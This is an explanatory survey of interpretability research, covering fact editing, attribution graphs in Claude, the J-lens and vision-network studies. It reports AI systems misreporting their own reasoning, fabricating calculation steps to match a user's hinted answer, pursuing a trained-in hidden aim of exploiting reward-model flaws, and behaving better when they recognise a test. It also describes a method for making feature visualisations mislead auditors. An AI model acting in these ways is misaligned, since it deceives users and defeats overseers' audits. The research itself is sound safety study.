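The name mover heads in GPT-2 copy a name from earlier in the sentence. But a model that continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" has to get the answer from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Researchers studying image classifiers had little reason to ask where a network stores such facts, whether it plans what it will write, or whether it describes its own reasoning accurately.

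### Tracing a fact to a layer

Researchers began with facts because these are easy to check. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that needs three runs of the model. In the first, the model processes the Space Needle prompt normally and the researchers save its internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which hides the subject from the model. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one saved state, at one token and one layer:

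```
effect of a state = P("Seattle") with noise and the state restored
                    − P("Seattle") with noise
```

If the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92 per cent to almost nothing, and restoring one state brings it back to 40 per cent, that state must carry much of the information the model needs to answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the outputs of MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve stored information about a subject at its last token, and that attention heads later move this information to the end of the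 prompt, where the model answers.

### Rewriting the fact

To test this, they tried to change single facts by editing one MLP layer, using a method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treated the layer's second grid of weights, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value v is what the layer then adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, a program first searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". It then changes W so that the old key produces the new value:

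```
new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ     with     Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)
```

C describes the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it keeps the disturbance to other facts small. In a layer with two neurons, and with C left out for simplicity, the edit might look like this:

```
old W        new W
2  0         0  0
0  3         5  3
```

If the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and an edit changes its value from (2, 0) to (0, 5), a subject with the key (0, 1) still gets (0, 3). But a subject with the key (1, 1), which overlaps with the Space Needle's, gets (0, 8) instead of (2, 3), so an edit can also affect related subjects.

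Meng and colleagues tested this on thousands of false facts that the model had originally considered unlikely. They checked whether the model now preferred the new answer, whether it still did so when they reworded the prompt, and whether it kept the right answer for similar subjects:

| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | Same after rewording | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
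| Ordinary training on the new fact | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary training damaged many neighbouring facts, while ROME left most of them alone. After researchers edited the model to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had changed more than the one statement it targeted, but it had also led the model to fabricate details. Edits also worked in only one direction, so changing where the model places the Space Needle does not change what it gives as Seattle's landmark, which needs a separate edit.

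On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, the same locations researchers had identified by causal tracing. This seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Why a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was

Averages over many facts can agree even if the method is wrong about each individual fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. Many of these facts appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should do worse on those facts.

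Edits were not more successful in the layers where tracing had located a fact. In layer 6, where people usually apply ROME to GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

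The result calls for some caution because ROME's average success was above 96 per cent in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods, a second model, and stricter measures of success such as reworded prompts. They then changed the task to resemble tracing more closely, by erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

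Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information about a subject over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing may still correctly locate the information in a normal run, and they credit it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token. But an edit that changes the answer as intended is weak evidence that the edited part was responsible for the original answer, and much interpretability research had relied on that kind of evidence.

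### How to trace an answer through features

Even correctly locating a fact in a model would not explain how the model uses it to reach an answer. To explain that, researchers needed to connect features into circuits, as Olah's group had done for car detection in InceptionV1. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a method for this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It uses transcoders, the networks that imitate an MLP layer using many rarely active features.

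The researchers begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one, which makes the resulting circuits much simpler:

```
features at layer n:             a_n = JumpReLU(E_n x_n)
imitated MLP output at layer n:  ŷ_n = D_1→n a_1 + D_2→n a_2 + … + D_n→n a_n
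```

Here x_n is the residual stream, and E and D are learned weight matrices. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises inaccurate imitation and too much activity.

The researchers then replace the model's MLP neurons with these features. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original for 50 per cent of prompts in a test that left out the easiest tokens. That is too inaccurate to explain the original, so for each prompt they add back the transcoder's error at each layer as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention shares and normalisation at their values from the original run, much as Elhage and colleagues did in their toy models.

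The replacement now gives exactly the original's output on that one prompt. And because everything else is fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum:

```
contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t
```

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. If a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the same feature, it contributes 2, so "say Austin" receives 5 in total. An attribution graph shows every such contribution as an arrow and runs from the tokens of the prompt to the predicted token.

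A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A program removes the parts that least influence the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other points the arrows connect, and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20 per cent. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand.

The error nodes guarantee that the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's, so the match doesn't show that both models reach the answer in the same way. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis, and researchers have to test it by changing features in the original model.

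### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then selling, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", but it might simply have learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

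The attribution graph showed a "Dallas" feature activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

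In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped the middle step. They replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The proposed mechanism predicted this specific answer, whereas a general disturbance might have changed the answer to anything. This makes the experiment stronger evidence than a ROME edit, where a program searches for whatever change produces the desired word. The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used this shortcut as well as the two-step route.

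### A rhyme chosen in advance

Although language models produce one token at a time, a model can represent possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

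When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The features also influenced earlier words in the line. They raised the probability of "like", since a comparison would lead naturally to the animal, and suppressing them changed that part of the line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time. Intervening at other positions in the "rabbit" poem did not affect the last word.

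This is good evidence that the model sometimes chooses a word well before writing it and works towards it, but it does not show how often. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had missed the plan.

### A sum that the model explains incorrectly

When the model was asked for 36 + 59, it answered 95. When asked how it got this, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph showed a different method. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95.

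The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no visible sum. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore affected the model's arithmetic in quite different settings, which is hard to explain if it was merely active during one kind of question without affecting the answer.

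Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation was wrong because the model had learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. Training had rewarded it for imitating its training data, in which people describe carrying the 1, but hadn't required the description to match its own calculation.

A wrong explanation matters more when someone relies on it to check an answer. In another test, the researchers gave the model a calculation that included multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. The model can't work out that cosine directly. The attribution graph showed it dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine, so that its calculation would give the suggested answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning led to those instead. By contrast, when the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it actually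 using the square root of 64, and a misleading hint did not change its final answer.

In these examples, the written reasoning only sometimes matched the model's computation, and a person couldn't always tell from reading it whether it did. Lindsey and colleagues could tell, but they chose the examples with a clear idea of what they would find. Their method also couldn't explain why the model used the hint, because it takes the attention shares as given.

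### How often attribution graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those explanations cover only a small part of what the model did. When the method works, a trained person can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the experiments needed to check it. So researchers can sometimes give a tested reason for an answer, but they can't yet expect to find a reason for any answer they choose.

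### Reading words that the model hasn't written

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a simpler method, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like the logit lens, the J-lens turns a model's internal state at any layer into a list of words, but it also corrects for how later layers change that state.

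In the earlier toy model, the unembedding matrix W_U scores "ing" as twice the first entry of the residual stream and "nes" as twice the second. Suppose an early layer stores "nes" in the first entry, and later layers usually move it to the second. If the early state is (3, 0), the logit lens gives "ing" a score of 6. A lens that accounts for the move turns the state into (0, 3) and gives "nes" a score of 6.

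To measure such changes, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in each entry at one layer would affect each entry at the last layer. They average the table of these effects, the Jacobian, over a thousand pieces of text, and over the current position and all later ones:

```
J_n = average of (change in final state / change in state at layer n)
scores at layer n = W_U · norm(J_n h_n)
```

The vector h_n is the state at layer n, and norm is the model's usual normalisation step. Because the average includes later positions, the lens finds words the model might use at some point, not only the next word. Averaging also removes effects specific to a single text. Gurnee and colleagues preferred this lens to the tuned lens, which tends to skip ahead to the final output and miss the intermediate steps.

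Only about 25 of the directions that the lens associates with words are strongly active at any moment. The paper calls combinations of a few such directions the J-space. The J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, so most of what the model represents lies outside it.

### Can the model report and use these words?

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the J-lens gave "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby. This change is unsurprising, because the lens finds directions that make the model produce certain words.

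Gurnee and colleagues ran a better test, which checked whether the rest of the model's representation of a concept could do the same thing. They split such representations into a J-space part, typically only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the remainder. They then gave both parts equal strength and repeated the exchange with each. The J-space part brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the remainder had no effect.

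Other tests concerned words the model wasn't about to produce. The researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens gave "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. When the model was told to ignore a topic, it represented the topic less than when told to concentrate on it, but more than when nobody had mentioned it.

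The J-space also seems to matter much more for some tasks than for others. When the model was given a Spanish text, its J-space contained "Spanish". After the researchers replaced this with "French", the model identified the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept writing in fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest contents of the J-space left most basic abilities intact but impaired more complex reasoning.

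Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech, memory and deliberate thought. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, says the results don't settle that question.

### Objections and an independent replication

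Anthropic asked outside experts to respond to the paper. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, welcomed the discovery. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which they wrote with colleagues, also describes important differences from the brain. People can hold only three or four things in working memory, while the J-space has 25 active directions, although many of these seem to be aspects of the same idea. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues added some evidence of this all-or-nothing entry in the model after seeing a draft of the commentary, but Dehaene and Naccache still did not consider it fully demonstrated. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops of activity, which a transformer largely lacks.

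Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, contributed to the same commentary. Nanda was less interested in the comparison with the brain than in whether the model has a working memory for the intermediate steps of a computation, and found the paper's evidence for that convincing. Nanda also reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from another company, so they don't depend on something peculiar to Claude.

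Nanda also considered a simpler explanation for the two-step answers. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital, without first identifying France. In that case, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well. In Claude, swapping the country worked much better than swapping the capital in the layers that seemed to lie between the two steps, which is evidence that the intermediate step is real. In some of the Qwen prompts Nanda looked at, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the simpler explanation may be right in some cases.

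The paper also gives new evidence for planning in poems, since swapping J-lens directions can change whether a model ends a line with "the coming fight" or "the morning light". The "rabbit" experiment supports the same conclusion with a different method, though both results come from Anthropic.

The J-lens can find only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and many models split even the number 22 into two tokens. Nanda expects it to miss important things and raise false alarms. It identifies what a model is representing without explaining how the model computed it, so it complements attribution graphs but can't replace them.

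### Finding a goal that a model was trained to hide

The original safety argument was that looking inside a model might reveal problems that testing would miss. To check this, researchers need a model with a problem they already know about. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues made one from a chatbot. Companies train chatbots to give replies that a separate network, the reward model, scores highly. Marks and colleagues trained theirs on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then rewarded the chatbot for exploiting some of these flaws and penalised replies that disclosed this.

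The chatbot also began to exploit other flaws that it had encountered only in the documents. For instance, it ended poems with verses about the poems themselves. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the aim inside the model and found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost only where the text discussed these flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they had with the chatbot, whatever the subject, but for only one of the same 100 questions when they were given without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verses from about 48 to 12 per cent. Among replies about law schools, it reduced the share that told the user to call the emergency services from 42 to 6 per cent.

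The model had also learned a direct habit of suggesting chocolate whenever it discussed recipes. This habit did not depend on the features for reward models, so the hidden aim only partly explained why the model suggested chocolate.

These researchers knew what they were looking for. Marks and colleagues had also set a harder test, in which four teams had to find the model's hidden aim without being told about it or the training. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data and trying prompts designed to reveal the aim. The result strongly supports giving auditors more access than prompting alone, but it doesn't show that they need interpretability, because the teams with the weights also had the data.

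### When a model recognises a test

Tests can also mislead, much as Olah had feared, if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. In some of Anthropic's safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found representations of "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space, even when the model's reply mentioned no suspicion. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before.

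A tester who saw only the original replies would have judged the model too favourably. But the intervention may have had side effects. Nanda points out that J-lens directions are only approximate, and that errors in them matter more when researchers change a model than when they observe it. Bad behaviour after such a change might not be exactly what the model would do in a real situation, but it is still a good reason not to trust the original test.

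The J-lens also produced the words "reward" and "bias" when applied to a model trained to exploit a reward model's flaws, and "secretly" and "trick" when applied to one inclined to write harmful code. These words would give an auditor leads, though someone had deliberately introduced the problem in both models.

Understanding a model might make it safer more directly, by helping researchers train it. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with words it might later use, training it to talk about ethics should change how it acts even when it isn't talking. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although they had never trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. This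 prediction about how to change a model held up, unlike the link between tracing and editing facts.

### What a clean result is worth

Showing that something is wrong with a model is easier than showing that nothing is. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and has a method that never raises false alarms but detects only a quarter of dangerous models. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to 24 per cent. If the method detected 95 per cent of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 2 per cent.

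Nobody knows how often attribution graphs reveal a problem when one exists. Lindsey and colleagues think there is a very significant chance that their method would miss a computation important for safety, so finding no problems should reassure people only slightly. They warn against overstating how ready the method is for safety audits.

### Complete understanding or useful tools?

One response to these limits is to keep working towards complete reverse engineering. Lindsey and colleagues argue for methods that start with as few assumptions as possible. They argue that as models become more capable, guessing the right hypothesis will become harder than testing it with a probe. For example, they had not expected the hidden-aim features to be active in every conversation, and no one would have trained a probe to check for that. A partial understanding can also miss a dangerous mechanism in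 the part of the model that remains unexplained.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to what it called "pragmatic" interpretability in late 2025. In this approach, researchers start from a particular safety problem, find a task on which they can measure progress, and use whatever method works best, even if it leaves most of the model unexplained. The poor results of sparse autoencoders compared with simple probes support this approach.

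Nanda judges the J-lens by the same standard. Nanda wants to use it in audits of Google's Gemini models because it takes few resources and may suggest things to investigate. Nanda would not be surprised if it were useless in any given case, but thinks that almost no existing interpretability technique does better. An ambitious researcher might object that measurable tasks are those where people already know the right answer. A method could do well on every model that was deliberately given a flaw and still miss a flaw that arose by itself.

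Researchers disagree mostly about where to put effort. Lindsey and colleagues regard simpler, targeted methods as complementary to their own, and the J-lens, which Nanda values for practical reasons, came from a project meant to answer a scientific question. But researchers who want a complete account of a model have to keep studying parts of it that may never help with a known safety problem, while pragmatic researchers have good reason to stop studying those parts.

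Barez and colleagues ask in their 2026 survey, "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?" They describe ways it can help, including editing what a model knows, steering its behaviour and monitoring it in use. But they consider it unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures, including those that behavioural tests already handle badly. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one safety method among many, to use alongside such tests.

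Their survey also covers ways the research could make things worse. Attackers could use knowledge of a model's internals, and interpretability could take money and people from safety work that would achieve more. A convincing but incomplete explanation could lead a company to release a model it would otherwise hold back.

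## What became of research on image networks?

After Olah's group turned to language models, other researchers kept studying InceptionV1 and asked whether newer image networks were easier to understand. They also studied vision transformers, which apply attention to images. This work can help researchers tell whether a difficulty in interpreting language models comes from text or from the transformer architecture.

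### Larger image networks are no easier to understand

Researchers had reason to hope that progress in image recognition would make networks easier to interpret. In a network with more neurons, features are less likely to have to share one, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like a person's. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on nine image classifiers in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The classifiers ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million images.

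The researchers used the same task as Borowski and colleagues, in which people use reference images to predict which of two photographs strongly activates a neuron. More than 1,900 people, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs, gave over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons. About 76,000 responses passed the checks for inattention and repeat participation.

With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, whichever network the neuron came from. They were no more accurate on any of the newer networks than on InceptionV1. They were less accurate on the two most recent designs, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, although most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant. Feature visualisations helped less than photographs for all nine networks.

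Even 80 per cent exaggerates how well people understood the neurons, because the main test, like the earlier one, used only the extremes of each neuron's range. For two of the networks, the researchers also ran the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualisations.

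Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes features line up with single neurons. If a larger network spreads its features over many neurons, its features could be more readable than its neurons. The networks they tested were also tiny by the standards of language models. A vision transformer with 22 billion weights existed by then, but its developers hadn't released the weights. The study shows that a moderate increase in size doesn't get rid of polysemantic neurons, but it leaves open whether dividing up the activations another way would give more readable units.

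### Feature visualisations can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make feature visualisations actively misleading.

Suppose a company wants to hide from an auditor that a neuron detects feathers. The network already has a neuron F for feathers and a neuron D for doughnuts. The company adds a small classifier E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by optimisation, and replaces the feather neuron's output with a new neuron A:

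```
A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
```

Here k is a large number, such as 100. For a photograph of a feather, with F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1, the first term is ReLU(−99) = 0 and the second is 8, so A responds exactly as F does. During feature visualisation E is 0, which removes F and leaves only D. The program therefore produces a picture of a doughnut for A, even though A doesn't respond to doughnuts in any photograph. The classifier can easily tell photographs from feature visualisations because optimisation starts from noise and never produces anything that looks much like a photograph.

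Geirhos and colleagues did this to every neuron in InceptionV1's last layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small change to the circuit, they could make a neuron's visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

Olah's group had studied an unmodified InceptionV1, so Geirhos and colleagues tested that network too. Each neuron in its last layer stands for one label, such as a breed of cat. An image optimised for that neuron should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of that breed do. But in the first two thirds of the layers, the activations were hardly more similar to those for photographs of the breed than to those for photographs of other things. The similarity increased only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisation doesn't explain how a network processes natural images.

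This conclusion is stronger for the last layer than for the early ones. An image optimised for a label passes through the whole network and can activate the label's neuron by many routes. A curve detector is only a few layers from the pixels, so fewer unusual routes lead to it.

The researchers also proved that knowing which inputs activate a neuron most and least reveals almost nothing about how it responds to other inputs, unless one already knows a great deal about the network. Similarly, someone who knows only the position and height of a mountain's summit can't work out the height of a nearby village. The proof means that visualisations can't guarantee an accurate account of a neuron's behaviour, but it doesn't show that they usually mislead. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using them to suggest hypotheses, as long as researchers confirm these with other evidence, as those studying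 curve detectors had done.

### The missing curve detectors

Sparse autoencoders became popular through work on language models. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied them to five early layers of InceptionV1, the image network studied in the original research. Earlier tests with drawn curves had shown gaps between the orientations covered by the ten known curve detectors. Gorton tested the new features with the same kind of curves. Some features matched the known neurons, and others responded to the missing orientations, which the network represents with combinations of neurons.

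Gorton also examined a neuron that Olah's group had been unable to categorise. The autoencoder split it into several features, including detectors for colour contrast and for gradual changes in brightness. It split another neuron, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, into a detector for each orientation and a third feature that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on total activity. The double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger. This fits the suspicion, but the penalty itself affects which features an autoencoder learns, so the network might still use the double curve.

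Gorton called the work "a very early report" and gave examples instead of a systematic count. InceptionV1's layers divide into parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton had trained autoencoders on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one. But experiments soon afterward found many features spread over several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and called for more research on the network as a whole.

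InceptionV1 was a good model for testing sparse autoencoders because researchers already knew what a curve detector should do and roughly where some were missing. Researchers rarely have such a clear idea of what an autoencoder trained on a language model should find.

### Words for CLIP's attention heads

Some versions of CLIP use a vision transformer to process the image. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) took the method Elhage and colleagues had used on small language models and applied it to this transformer, splitting CLIP's final representation of an image into contributions from its heads and MLP layers. CLIP also turns captions into lists of numbers directly comparable to those for images, so researchers can find the caption that best matches a single head's contribution, much as the logit lens matches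 an intermediate state with tokens.

Gandelsman and colleagues collected 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, a program measured how well every description matched the head's output on many images and selected the one whose match varied most across them. It then removed that description's direction from the outputs and repeated these steps to find the next description. The descriptions selected for one head included "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", which suggests that the head deals with shape. Other heads seemed to deal with colours, places or the number of objects.

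The researchers then tested how much these descriptions captured. For each head in the last four attention layers, they kept only the part of the output that 60 descriptions could express, and they replaced everything else with its average. The model's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3 to 72.8 per cent. This test measures only direct contributions to the final representation, so earlier layers and MLP layers may still matter a great deal because later heads use their output.

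Gandelsman and colleagues also used the labels to make CLIP rely less on backgrounds. They tested it on pictures of water birds and land birds against water or land, where the background tends to mislead it. When they removed the heads whose descriptions concerned places, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7 per cent in the best of five attempts, so knowing which heads to remove clearly helped. But in a larger version of CLIP, the same method raised the figure only from 37.2 to 43.3 per cent, and not every head had a clear role.

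### Does the difficulty come from text or from the transformer?

A vision transformer and a convolutional network can learn from the same photographs, unlike InceptionV1 and a language model, so only the architecture can explain any differences between them. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets. For each pair of layers, it measured how closely the similarities between images in one layer matched those in the other.

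The early and late layers of a vision transformer were much more alike than those of a ResNet. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, so the ResNet needed more layers to compute similar representations. One reason may be that a convolutional filter takes input only from neighbouring positions, while some attention heads in a transformer's first layers already gather information from across the image. Heads that attended to nearby patches produced representations similar to those of early ResNet layers, and the similarity fell steadily as heads attended to more distant patches.

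Whether vision transformers learned to attend to nearby patches depended partly on how much data they were trained on. Large ones trained only on ImageNet didn't learn to do this in their early layers, and they performed much worse than those trained on a far larger collection of images. Convolutional networks don't have to learn to focus on nearby pixels, because their architecture builds it in.

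The architecture therefore affects what a network learns from the same images, but this doesn't mean it makes single neurons harder to interpret. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) states that neurons in vision transformers are more polysemantic than those in convolutional networks, but two of the three works it cites for this are papers by Elhage and colleagues on language models and toy networks. The human study by Zimmermann and colleagues is more direct evidence. Its vision transformer did worse than InceptionV1, but so did ConvNeXt, which has no attention heads, so attention can't be the whole explanation. This makes it somewhat more likely that neurons in language models are so hard to interpret because text has many rare features, though the support is weak because the study didn't include any language models.

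For feature visualisation, however, transformers seem to present difficulties of their own, even without discrete tokens. The problem of landing between words doesn't arise in a vision transformer, but Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no feature visualisation method for these networks had won general acceptance. The 2025 paper also reports that their gradients are noisy and need correcting.

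### From lines to curves in a vision transformer

Vision transformers also let researchers test whether circuits recur in a different architecture. For the residual replacement model, one team trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of three vision transformers, including CLIP's, and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. People who didn't know whether they were looking at a neuron or a feature found features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. Sixteen participants from outside the field also found the features easier to interpret.

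Tracing how features affect one another is harder in an image model than in a language model, because one image gives hundreds of patches and a graph of the connections between them is too large to read. The researchers therefore average each feature over all patches and follow its effects from the residual stream at one layer to the next. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the graph starts with features for green. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6 and features for round fruit at layer 8. At layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combines the colour with the shape.

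Researchers used the same method to show how one vision transformer detects curves. Features for colour contrast feed a line detector, line detectors feed a curve detector, and curve detectors combine into a more complex one. InceptionV1 goes through similar stages. The transformer's curve detectors also respond to different angles and together cover the full range. This is better evidence for universality than Olah and colleagues had in 2020, because it comes from a different architecture.

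The two circuits could still work differently in detail. Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt InceptionV1's circuit by hand, but this work doesn't do the same for the transformer's. The residual replacement model uses gradients to estimate which features affect later ones, and doesn't explain what the attention heads and MLP layers do in between.

Tests of the circuits also gave mixed results. In a vision transformer trained to classify photographs, circuits made of features accounted for 94 per cent of the score for a label, compared with 61 per cent for circuits made of neurons. Removing a circuit's features at one layer weakened its later features by an average of 55 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for circuits chosen at random. The circuits therefore reproduced the network's answer better than they captured the steps that led to it.

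### Do different networks learn the same features?

The clearest cases of universality are simple features in early layers, such as lines and curves. Later layers may have less in common, since Raghu and colleagues found that the last third of a vision transformer's layers didn't closely resemble any part of a ResNet. They think these layers mainly process a special token that the transformer uses to produce its answer. A ResNet has no such token.

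Some features seem to depend more on architecture than on data. The vision transformers had features that responded to a particular row, column or patch of the image, whatever the image showed. Researchers had found similar position features in language models. This makes sense because attention by itself doesn't track order, so both kinds of transformer need information about where each token or patch is.

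A bolder idea, known as the "Platonic representation hypothesis", is that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, come to represent the world in similar ways. Barez and colleagues count it among the field's core hypotheses. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to both the bridge's name and photographs of it, but this may not support the hypothesis, because Claude had been trained on both text and images and may have learned the connection during that training.

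A better test would be to join two networks that were trained separately. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a vision transformer to a language model, kept the weights of both fixed, and trained only a linear adapter between them, which converts each image representation into weighted sums of its entries. Because its weights are fixed, the language model can't develop new features for images. If a photograph of a dog activates the features the language model already uses for the word "dog", the two networks must have organised that information in compatible ways.

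### How much attention should images get?

By 2024 researchers had many more tools and results for language models than for image networks. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024), a post written in collaboration with Nanda, argued that this gap was a problem for safety. The most capable models were increasingly multimodal, handling images or other data as well as text, so understanding only how they processed text would not be enough.

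Joseph also led the development of Prisma, a free toolkit for interpreting vision transformers. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) attributed the slower progress on vision to a lack of accessible software and pretrained networks. If they are right, the neglect of images was partly self-reinforcing, since newcomers would have chosen the kind of model that already had good tools.

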